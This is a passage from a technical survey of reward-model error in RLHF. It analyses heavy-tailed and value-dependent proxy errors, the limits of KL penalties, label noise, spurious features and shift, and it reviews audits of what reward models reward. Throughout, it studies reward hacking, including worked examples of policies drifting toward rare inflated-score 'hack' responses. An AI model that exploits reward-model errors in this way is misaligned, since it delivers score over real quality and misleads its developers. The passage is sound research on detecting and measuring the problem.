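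With exponential error, the advantage is constant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a V spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the threshold passes 1, raising it further doesn't change the average V of the responses that pass, and their scores are uncorrelated with V. If the error averages 0.1, for example, selection raises the average V from 0.5 to at most 0.9.

With power-law error, the advantage disappears. A response passes a very high threshold because its error is huge, and its V is no better than average. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, the expected V returns to its average before selection as the threshold rises. Almost all of the gain in the score then comes from X. In a numerical example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, V first rises and then drops sharply back to its average, even though the proxy's overall correlation with V is above 0.9999.

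Among the selected responses, the score can become negatively correlated with V. The lower a response's V, the larger its error must be to pass the threshold, and under a power law the expected overshoot is proportional to that required error. With a tail of x^(−2.5) and a threshold of 2, responses with V = 0 that pass score 3.3 on average, while those with V = 1 score only 2.7. El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that with errors of this kind, even a proxy with a 0.99 correlation to V may not be safe for selecting fewer than the top 14% of responses.

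A heavy-tailed error does no harm if V has an even heavier tail. High scores then come mostly from high V, and the proxy becomes more reliable among the best responses. If both tails follow power laws and the error's is heavier, the harm may not appear until selection is very strong. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it appears only when selection keeps about one response in 4 million.

If the error is independent of V, selecting responses that score above a threshold also cannot lower the average V, however heavy the error's tail, because a better response is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass. At worst, the average does not improve. Such selection is therefore never hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires the true reward to fall below the base policy's.

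### Why a KL penalty does not cure heavy tails

Developers hope that a KL penalty will keep the policy where the scores are still reliable. If the error X is independent of V and its tail is light enough, the penalised policy reaches the same V as it would by optimising the true reward with the same β, though it moves further from the reference policy than necessary. This is because the factor exp(U/β) in the formula for the optimal policy equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Since X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of V and cancels out.

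If the error has a heavy tail, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite and no optimal policy exists. Kwa and colleagues show that some policies get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference. For example, suppose the probability of an error above x is x^(−3). A policy could copy the reference 99% of the time and produce responses with errors above 1,000 the other 1%. This would add at least 10 points to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead produced errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, it would still gain at least 10 points, but the divergence would be about 0.0003 nats.

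Raising β does not help, because the policy can always shift toward rarer and larger errors until the penalty is negligible. If V has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference has nearly the same average V, so the gain in score is almost entirely error. If the error is normally distributed, raising its average by 10 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats from the reference.

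The result shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case V might still improve. They also note that a real reward model has a finite number of possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The practical concern is a reward model whose scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range a policy can reach.

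Capping the score prevents the problem but can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are themselves heavy-tailed. A cap would give the agent no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

### When the error depends on the value

Independence is a strong assumption, because a reward model may overrate bad answers in particular, for instance if it scores confident mistakes as highly as confident truths. Then light-tailed errors are no longer enough to ensure that optimizing the score also raises V.

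Suppose that V and X are jointly normal, with variances of 1 and 4. The expected change in V for each extra point of score is

(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X)).

If V and X are independent, this reduces to the ratio that Gao and colleagues used for random noise, and V rises by 0.2 for each point of score. If their covariance is −1.6, this is −0.6/1.8, and V falls by a third of a point for each point of score. A 3-point gain in score then combines a 1-point loss in V with a 4-point rise in error. Each extra unit of V comes with 1.6 units less error on average, so better responses tend to score lower. Selecting the top 1% of responses by score would raise V by about 1.2 standard deviations if V and X are independent, and lower it by the same amount if their covariance is −1.6.

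Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify the possible outcomes without assuming independence:

| Outcome | Correlation of score and V among selected responses | Expected V as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
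| Strong | Any | Falls to its minimum |

The definitions of "strong" and "weak" vary between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call an effect strong when the correlation among selected responses turns negative, even if V only returns to its average. In the table, that would be a weak effect.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that when both V and X have light tails, the effect remains benign even if V and X are dependent. Their result for normal distributions, however, assumes that V has a larger variance than X. This guarantees that the numerator above is positive, because the covariance can't then be negative enough to outweigh Var(V). The example with variances of 1 and 4 breaks this assumption, and its effect is benign when V and X are independent but strong when their covariance is −1.6. For normal distributions in general, the effect is benign only if Var(V) + Cov(V, X) is positive, which light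 tails alone do not ensure.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that a negative covariance between V and X increases the gain in V per point of score when V varies more than X, and reduces it when X varies more.

They also give a heavy-tailed example in which the largest errors occur on the worst responses, and V falls to its minimum as selection tightens. V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected V to a quarter in one version and to a sixteenth in a lighter-tailed version. So tail thickness can be a poor guide to the damage if the analyst does not know which responses have the large errors.

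The normal example is limited as a model of reward hacking because its slope is the same at every score. V can rise throughout or fall throughout, but it can't rise and then fall as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. A proxy with a negative slope is also negatively correlated with V before any optimisation, which an ordinary accuracy test would probably reveal. The dangerous proxies work well on typical responses but fail on extreme ones.

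### Unbiased errors can still be harmful

V may not be safe even if the reward model neither overrates nor underrates any level of quality on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. For mediocre responses, those with V between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. All other responses have no error. The average error is therefore zero at every V.

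An excellent response can score above 6 only if its V is above 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. Mediocre responses score above 6 about once in 800 draws, because some get a large positive error. Strict selection therefore picks almost only mediocre responses.

As the threshold rises, the expected V approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better responses within the mediocre range are still more likely to pass than the others. The expected V does return to 0, and selection gains nothing, if the example is changed slightly so that the errors are most variable at V = 0 and become steadily less variable on either side (say, with a variance of 4/(1 + V²)). In both cases, V stops improving under selection that would have raised it without limit if the error had been independent of V.

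The result is worse if extreme errors are more likely for bad responses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every V, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse responses. The expected V then falls towards minus infinity as selection tightens. The fall is extremely slow, roughly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the threshold, so the case is better evidence of what is possible than of what a developer should expect. It does show that a developer can't rule out harm by measuring only the mean and variance of the errors at each level of quality.

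### Tails in actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for the chat texts. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

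Since sampling rarely finds extreme cases, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was of little use for reward hacking. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points. Its KL divergence would be about 13 nats, more than twice that of best-of-1,000 sampling.

These tests measured the tail of the score U, not of the error X. Kwa and colleagues consider light-tailed scores strong evidence of light-tailed errors, though they acknowledge that heavy tails in the error and the true value could in principle cancel. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and both reward models are small by 2026 standards.

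If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value V, more optimisation should not reduce the true reward, yet Gao and colleagues observed that it did. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on V, because responses with very high errors tend to have features that people dislike. They also suggest that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavier tails. Dependence seems the most plausible of the three explanations, but neither group measured it directly.

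### Label noise

The error X has several causes, and they call for different remedies. One is that some of the training labels are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, show how wrong labels enter the training loss. Let ρ(x) be the probability that the label for example x is wrong. The expected loss on that example is

(1 − ρ(x)) × (loss against the correct label) + ρ(x) × (loss against a wrong label).

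Training minimises the whole sum, so the reward model partly learns to reproduce the mistakes, and more data of the same kind does not change the weights.

Labelling mistakes do limited harm if they are equally likely on every comparison. Suppose the true scores of two responses differ by 3 points, and careful raters would prefer the better one 95% of the time. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, the better response is labelled as better only 77% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1.2 points. The ranking stays the same, but the smaller gap weakens optimisation much as a larger β would.

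Rater mistakes that depend on the response are more serious than those that don't. If raters miss a factual error in polished answers more than half the time, wrong labels outnumber correct ones and the reward model learns to prefer the polished but incorrect answer. The label noise is then a systematic error that a policy can exploit.

Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in five public preference datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels likely to be wrong without a reference set of correct ones. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The last two figures seem implausibly high as rates of human error, since labels assigned by coin toss would be wrong half the time. They probably include many cases where reasonable people disagree or where the label is hard to predict.

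Estimates like these don't require access to V, but they measure only inconsistency in the labels. If every rater preferred confident answers regardless of accuracy, the labels would be consistent and such a tool would be unlikely to flag them.

### Spurious features

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, represents a misspecified reward as a mixture:

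r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the probability that a response is acceptable, s is the strength of a spurious feature, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the reward is aligned with q. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each level of q by exp(αq/β) and by a second factor, the average of exp((1 − α)s/β) among responses with that q. If s is independent of q, the second factor is constant and cancels. If the strongest spurious features occur on poor responses, the second factor favours those responses, and increasingly so as β falls.

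Gans illustrates this with three possible responses and α = 0.6:

| Response | Reference probability | q | s | Score r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy the average q is 0.743, and the score has a correlation of 0.88 with q. The reward model looks good because the hack is rare. Gans points out that as β approaches zero, the policy produces only the hack and the average q falls to 0.4. The same formula gives the values in between:

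| β | Share of hacks | Average q |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |

Quality rises at first because the policy replaces fair responses with good ones, then falls as it replaces good responses with hacks. So a single rare response with a slightly inflated score is enough to produce the rise and fall seen in experiments, even without any heavy tail.

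The mixture also shows why an analyst must put V and the score on the same scale before subtracting. Subtracting q directly from r leaves an error of (1 − α)(s − q), which is negatively correlated with q even if s is independent of it. Dividing r by α first leaves an error of (1 − α)s/α, which is independent of q whenever s is. This rescaling doesn't change how the reward model ranks responses, so some of the apparent dependence between error and true value can be an artefact of the scale.

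Without access to V, an analyst can estimate how strongly the score responds to a named feature but cannot estimate α, because the analyst cannot tell from scores alone whether the feature is spurious.

### Shift between training and policy responses

A reward model usually learns from responses that an early policy wrote, but has to score the responses of later ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separate the resulting error from the error due to limited data. If the reward model cannot represent people's preferences perfectly, the version that best fits preferences on the early policy's responses is generally not the one that fits best on the later policy's, so even unlimited comparisons from the early policy would not remove this error.

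The correction weights each training pair by the probability of both responses under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. If each response is twice as likely under the new policy, the pair counts four times as much. Developers can compute these weights from the two policies alone. The method needs no new responses or labels because it assumes that people's preference between two given responses has not changed.

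The weights can become very large. If every token in two 100-token answers becomes 5% more likely, the pair's weight is about 17,000, and a few such pairs could dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which would reduce a weight of 17,000 to about 1.01. This makes training stable but removes most of the correction.

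Their full method improved the policies, as judged by a larger reward model used in place of people. In a single-run comparison on summarisation, the win rate against reference summaries was 59.6% with standard training, 68.6% with one retrained reward model and 71.7% with two. But keeping the original reward model and measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy gave 67.5%, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much of the error came from shift.

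The reweighted loss estimates how badly the reward model would predict the raters' choices on the new policy's responses. It doesn't require access to V, but it carries over any mistakes the raters made. It also works only if some of the old responses resemble the new ones. In Gans's example, a dataset of 50 responses from the reference policy would contain about one hack. A smaller dataset might contain none, and reweighting can't recover information about responses that are missing from the data.

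### What remains hidden without V

Noise, spurious features and shift overlap, so separate estimates of them need not add up to X. The hack in Gans's example has a spurious feature and is also a case of shift, because its share of responses grows from 2% to 69%. If raters had mislabelled it because it looked impressive, it would also count as label noise.

Scores alone cannot determine the total error either, because any guess at V implies an X that makes the sum correct. But a developer can have careful judges, or an automatic check where one exists, assess a sample of responses from before and after optimisation. If the assessments and scores are on the same scale, the change in the assessments estimates the gain in V, and the rest of the gain in the score is error.

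Tails are easier to study, because a developer can score as many responses as the budget allows and look at the extremes. Finding out whether the largest errors fall on good or bad responses requires some measure of V. This second question matters more if Kwa and colleagues are right about why true reward declines.

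## Regressing reward scores on features of the response

An analyst can identify which features of a response accompany a high score even without a measure of true value. The usual method is to label a large set of responses for features such as helpfulness or eloquence, then regress the reward model's scores on the labels. Each coefficient estimates how much higher the score is when a response has that feature and its other labels stay the same. The method takes little work and covers real data because the analyst doesn't alter any responses, but it depends on the variation in the data.

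### Feature imprint

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study what a reward model learned from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 pairs of dialogues. Raters had chosen the more helpful or less harmful response in each pair. The study compared two 435-million-parameter reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both were trained on three other datasets, which covered question answering, summaries and instructions, but only one was also trained on HH-RLHF, so differences between the two should mostly reflect that dataset.

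GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for 19 features, nearly all of them as true or false. Revel and colleagues call helpfulness and harmlessness target features, because reward models are supposed to learn them from this dataset. They call the other 17 spoiler features, meaning features that a reward model may pick up by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone. The regression is

score = α_i + β1·f1 + β2·f2 + … + error,

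where each f is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not, and α_i is a constant for pair i. The constant absorbs everything the two responses share, including the prompt. With two responses per pair, this is the same as regressing the difference between their scores on the differences between their labels. That suits a reward model, because its scores are comparable only within a prompt. It also means that the estimate for a feature comes mainly from pairs in which one response has the feature and the other lacks it.

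Revel and colleagues call each β a feature imprint. These are some of the imprints in the two reward models:

| Feature | Without HH-RLHF | With HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment (one step more positive) | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks someone's privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |
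| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The two reward models' scores span similar ranges (about 14 and 15 points), so comparing their coefficients is reasonable. HH-RLHF seems to have taught the second model to reward harmlessness and privacy protection, and to give less weight to eloquence. But the second model still gives a sizeable bonus for eloquence, and it gives a larger bonus for a positive tone than the first model does.

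The coefficients on coherence and honesty are negative, but each describes only what that feature adds to the score once helpfulness and the other labels are known. They don't show that the reward model penalizes coherence or honesty overall. Raters favored coherent responses, which made up 87% of chosen responses and 80% of rejected ones. Helpful responses are usually coherent too, so relatively unusual responses may determine the coefficient on coherence.

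A feature can have a large coefficient and still explain little of the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 94.2% of chosen responses and 89.5% of rejected ones as harmless. Multiplying this gap of 0.047 by the harmlessness coefficient of 2.09 gives a contribution of about 0.10 points. Helpfulness contributes 0.09, although its coefficient is only half as large, while sentiment contributes 0.06 and eloquence 0.05. Refusals contribute nothing because they were equally common among chosen and rejected responses. But if their coefficient of 0.61 reflects a real effect, a policy could still raise its score by refusing more often.

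### Disagreements between the reward model and the raters

The reward model trained on HH-RLHF ranked 74% of the pairs as the raters had, compared with 57% for the other model. Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% alignment resistance. This is a high error rate for data that the model had seen in training. Both models ranked 18% of all pairs wrongly, and only the model trained on HH-RLHF ranked the other 8% wrongly.

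To find out whether the raters or the reward models were at fault, Revel and colleagues inferred from the helpfulness and harmlessness labels which response GPT-4 Turbo would have preferred. In 73% of pairs, both responses had the same labels, so there was no preference. In the remaining pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's preference matched the raters' choice 86% of the time when both reward models had ranked the pair correctly, but only 34% of the time when both had ranked it wrongly. So in these pairs, when both reward models disagreed with a rater, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too.

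Revel and colleagues conclude that noisy human labels are partly responsible. That fits the estimate by Pan and colleagues that 39% of HH-RLHF labels are suspect. But language models may share biases, such as a weakness for fluent text, so their agreement with each other is not independent evidence that the rater was wrong. A careful human review of a few hundred of these pairs would be more convincing.

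In a further regression, the reward model made more errors when the rejected response was eloquent, harmless or a refusal. This result is hard to interpret, because any reward model that gives eloquent responses higher scores will tend to misrank pairs in which the rater rejected the eloquent response. The same pattern would appear whether the rater or the reward model was mistaken.

### Learning the features from the data

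A regression on a fixed list can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, therefore learn the features from the response pairs themselves. Their method has several steps:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
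2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite these differences using a dictionary of 32 features, with about four active in each pair. The sign of a feature shows which response has more of it.
3. Ask a language model to describe each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong. A typical description is "uses emojis".
4. Have another language model apply the description to 300 other pairs, and keep the feature only if the results correlate significantly with its actual values.
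5. Regress the raters' choices on each remaining feature, controlling for the difference in length.

About 20 of the 32 features pass the fourth step in a typical dataset. The average correlation is only 0.33, so the descriptions are approximate. Unlike SEAL, the last step explains the raters' choices instead of a reward model's scores. The coefficients therefore show what a reward model could learn from the data, which may differ from what any particular one has learned.

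Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the features predict choices. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5. The average over five datasets was 0.67 for the sparse features and 0.77 for a 3-billion-parameter reward model. On average, the features captured 67% of the reward model's advantage over chance, but this ranged from 93% on LMArena, where visitors to a website compare chatbots, to 30% on HH-RLHF, the dataset that SEAL examined. So a short list of features may leave out most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF.

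One reason may be that the features describe the responses but not the prompts. Adding interactions between prompt and response to the full embeddings raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.65 to 0.67, still well below the reward model's 0.79. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how raters judge maths or code.

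### Unwanted preferences

The method revealed several preferences that a developer would probably not want a reward model to learn:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

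Movva and colleagues found that LMArena responses with high values of the refusal feature were correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with an unsafe answer that the user had preferred. HH-RLHF raters instead penalised responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests. Developers who combine the two datasets would be training on contradictory signals.

The result for Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about people's values, shows why analysts need to read the examples as well as the coefficients. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic in general, including in answers to people who had asked about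 it.

To test the refusal finding, they took the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature and reversed the labels of up to 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where random guessing would score 25%. After 1,000 reversals it scored 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other sections. This is much better evidence than a coefficient alone, because it shows that changing these examples changes what a reward model learns. It doesn't show that users disliked refusal itself, since the unsafe answers may have appealed to them for other reasons.

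A coefficient can also hide disagreement among raters. Raters in Community Alignment strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A reward model that learns the average would be consistently wrong about those raters' preference.

### Asking a language model for the features

Another approach is to ask a language model why someone might prefer one response to another. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) does this for individual preference pairs, then groups the proposed reasons and tests them with AI annotators to produce a short list of written principles. Such principles tend to be broad, for example that a response should answer the question directly and specifically.

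Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using ten features per method on each. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted raters' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles captured LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. When they put both sets in the same regressions, 34 features and 21 principles were significant, so each method found something the other had missed. The principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The comparison would carry more weight if a third party had run it.

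*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses language models to narrow down the explanations available to a preference model. Its example is a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student liked the small classes, and nobody would guess a preference for names early in the alphabet. A standard preference model has no such background knowledge, so it treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

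To supply this knowledge, Wojtowicz and colleagues ask a language model for reasons to choose each option and condense the answers into 10 or 15 named dimensions. The language model then compares pairs of options on each dimension. A regression uses these comparisons to find each dimension's direction in an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Finally, they fit a person's choices using only these directions.

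In experiments with about 450 people each, participants made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. The named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. But for films, the directions that captured the most variation did equally well, so good predictions don't prove that the names are the right explanation.

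Some participants could also confirm or remove the reasons the model had inferred. This raised accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas. It made no significant difference to accuracy for films, but people clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes. An explanation that raters endorse may therefore be no better at predicting their choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to language models' responses, without testing it on people. The 15 dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 15% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. This doesn't necessarily mean that the list misses important preferences, because some of the variation may not matter to anyone. The dimensions also overlapped more than in the other domains, as expected for a list that includes conciseness, efficiency and depth. Their average independence score was 0.54, where 1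 means no overlap. This score is the reciprocal of the variance inflation factor, so for a dimension with an average score, the variance of the estimated coefficient would be about 1.9 times what it would be without overlap.

### Reporting uncertainty when features are correlated

SEAL's coefficients have very small standard errors. The standard error for helpfulness is 0.009, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.06 to 1.09 for the coefficient. That interval accounts for sampling error and correlation among the listed features, but it assumes that the list and the labels are correct. Separate intervals for each coefficient also don't show which combinations of coefficients fit the data.

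Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over reward weights instead of a single best set. They start with a language model that has been through training to make it less toxic, and treat its responses as preferred to those of the original model. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a response's embedding. Before seeing any data, they assume that each weight follows a bell curve centred on zero. Bayes' rule then gives

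P(weights | data) ∝ P(weights) × P(data | weights),

where the last term comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. A wide distribution means that many different rewards could explain the same behaviour.

The earlier example shows what this distribution should look like. In that example, extra words always came with an extra fact, and the two together were worth 2 points. Suppose each weight has a prior standard deviation of 2. After about 950 comparisons, the 95% range for the sum of the two weights would be 1.8 to 2.2. The range for either weight alone would still be about −1.8 to 3.8, and the correlation between the weights would be close to −1, because a higher value for words requires a lower value for facts. A useful report would include these ranges and the correlation, to show that the sum is well established but its division between words and facts is unknown.

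Bou and colleagues add data in several rounds and treat a narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is decreasing. However, their approximation ignores correlations between the weights, so it in effect measures the uncertainty about one weight as if the other were already known. In the words-and-facts example, it would give each weight a range of only about 0.8 to 1.2, and the distribution would narrow with every round even though the data never separated words from facts. The approximation makes the calculation manageable for an embedding with thousands of numbers, but an analyst with 20 or 30 named features could calculate the correlations in full.

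Bou and colleagues also propose adding irrelevant keywords to the text and checking whether the estimated uncertainty rises. If it falls, the inferred reward may rely on a shortcut. They also trained the original model on the inferred reward and report a reduction in toxicity comparable to that from the true reward, which in this experiment was a toxicity classifier. This shows that the inferred reward can be used to reduce toxicity, but its individual weights may still be wrong, because any division of weight between words and facts would work as long as the two kept occurring together.

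### What the coefficients depend on

Omitted-variable bias is a serious concern for SEAL because its list of features leaves out length, which may correlate with helpfulness and eloquence. The helpfulness labels have only two values, so the coefficient on eloquence may also reflect differences in quality between two responses that both count as helpful. Revel and colleagues drop any feature when the others predict more than 80% of its variation. This makes the remaining estimates more precise, but the coefficients on the remaining features then include the effect of the dropped one.

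Movva and colleagues control for length but otherwise estimate each feature's effect separately, so the same effect can be attributed to several correlated features. When they ran joint regressions on the ten strongest features in each of five datasets, 47 of the 50 remained significant. This rules out most of these features being complete duplicates of one another, but the estimated sizes of their effects could still be wrong.

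The choice of labeller matters most for the features that are hardest to define. Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models relabel 1% of HH-RLHF. Both models' harmlessness labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but some of the labels for eloquence and sentiment were uncorrelated. Eloquence and sentiment are the two spoiler features with the largest positive coefficients, and a different labeller might have given quite different results for them.

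The coefficients also depend on how the responses were generated. The responses in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contentious topics, come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Those in Community Alignment come from one model that was prompted for responses with diverse values, so they differ more in content. Movva and colleagues point out that a preference for a feature can't be measured if the feature never differs within a pair. The same problem arises for a reward model's scores if the audit distribution lacks features that a policy later exploits. Repeating the regression on responses from the trained policy would be an easy way to check for this.

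Most of these regressions also assume that a feature has the same effect everywhere. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt as explicit inputs to reward models for HH-RLHF, and the best AUC rose from below 0.74 with text alone to 0.84. They report that individual features had weak effects but interactions between them influenced what the models learned. The effect of refusal probably also depends on the prompt, since refusing is a good response to a dangerous request but a bad one to a harmless request. SEAL's refusal coefficient of 0.61 averages over both kinds of request.

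A coefficient may not predict the effect of changing a response. Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while preserving their meaning. When the chosen response lost its positive tone or the rejected one gained it, the odds of a new ranking error rose by roughly a tenth. Changes in eloquence had no detectable effect, even though eloquence had a slightly larger coefficient than sentiment. The regression may have overstated the effect of eloquence, but the evidence is weak because the sample was small and the eloquence labels were unreliable.

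The analyst judges which features are spoilers before running the regression. Revel and colleagues chose two targets and counted everything else as a spoiler, which puts honesty in the same category as eloquence. A developer who wanted honest answers would count honesty as a target and worry about its negative coefficient, and another might see refusing dangerous requests as the purpose of the training.

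## Changing one attribute of a response and rescoring it

Regression coefficients describe the responses in a dataset. An analyst who can run the reward model can also rewrite a response so that one attribute changes, score both versions, and average the difference over many responses. If a cheerful film review scores 2.0 and the same review in a gloomy tone scores 1.4, the change in tone lowered that review's score by 0.6 points.

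Changing only the tone of a review and rescoring it measures the causal effect of tone on the reward model's score. Cheerful reviews in the dataset may also be longer or better spelled, but that can't affect the comparison if both versions have the same length and spelling. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but a reward model can score both versions of a review. The difficulty is writing the second version. A person can write a few by hand, but thousands require a language model, and language models tend to change other attributes even when instructed not to.

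### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for these unrequested changes by rewriting each response twice. In one test, they planted typos in film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When they asked GPT-4o to make it begin with a consonant, GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. They then had GPT-4o change the rewrite to begin with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so the difference between their scores gives the effect of the vowel alone, which here is zero.

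For each response, the method calculates one of two differences:

- If the response has the attribute: score(attribute removed, then restored) − score(attribute removed).
- If the response lacks the attribute: score(attribute added) − score(attribute added, then removed).

RATE averages these differences over all the responses. It also gives separate averages for responses that had the attribute and responses that lacked it, because the two averages can differ substantially.

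A single rewrite misestimates an attribute's effect because the rewriter also polishes the response. If the attribute is worth e points and the polish adds p points, adding the attribute appears to raise the score by e + p, while removing it appears to lower the score by only e − p. These errors cancel without a second rewrite if the responses with and without the attribute are equally numerous and equally in need of polish. They don't cancel if responses with the attribute tend to be sloppier, as in the typo test.

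Reber and colleagues also print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written by internet users, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. One is a short answer about the history of shooting games, written without capital letters. It scored 0.117, a longer rewrite scored 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147. The apparent effect of length is 0.038 when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, and 0.007 when it is compared with the shortened rewrite. Over all eight answers, the averages are 0.019 and 0.002. Eight answers are too few to measure the effect of length, but in this sample most of the apparent effect came from the rewriting.

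The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average needs two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it makes a text gloomier as when it makes it more cheerful. The other is that the score is the sum of a part that depends only on the side effects and a part that depends only on everything else. If only this second assumption fails, RATE still measures the attribute's effect in rewritten texts. Suppose a cheerful tone is worth 1 point in a clean text and 0.5 in a text full of typos. RATE would report 1, because it compares only cleaned-up texts. This may be the more useful number, since the policies developers train also write clean text.

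### Tests of the method

In the typo test, the effect of starting with a vowel should be close to zero. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, RATE's estimate stayed close to zero, but the single-rewrite and naive estimates became increasingly negative. The naive estimate is the average score of reviews with the attribute minus the average score of those without it.

Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since a review's length should have almost no effect on whether the classifier judges it positive. Across samples of about 9,000 film reviews, Reber and colleagues raised the share of long reviews from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and lowered it from 50% to 0% among negative ones. The naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's did not drift. Reber and colleagues got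 similar results for the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, using 5,148 responses and varying the correlation between helpfulness and complexity.

These tests show that RATE is robust to correlations in the dataset. They are weaker evidence that it measures the size of an effect correctly, because both known effects were about zero, and a method that always returned zero would have passed. Helpfulness should have a positive effect, but nobody knows how large it is. Testing RATE on a reward model built to give a known bonus would show whether it measures size correctly.

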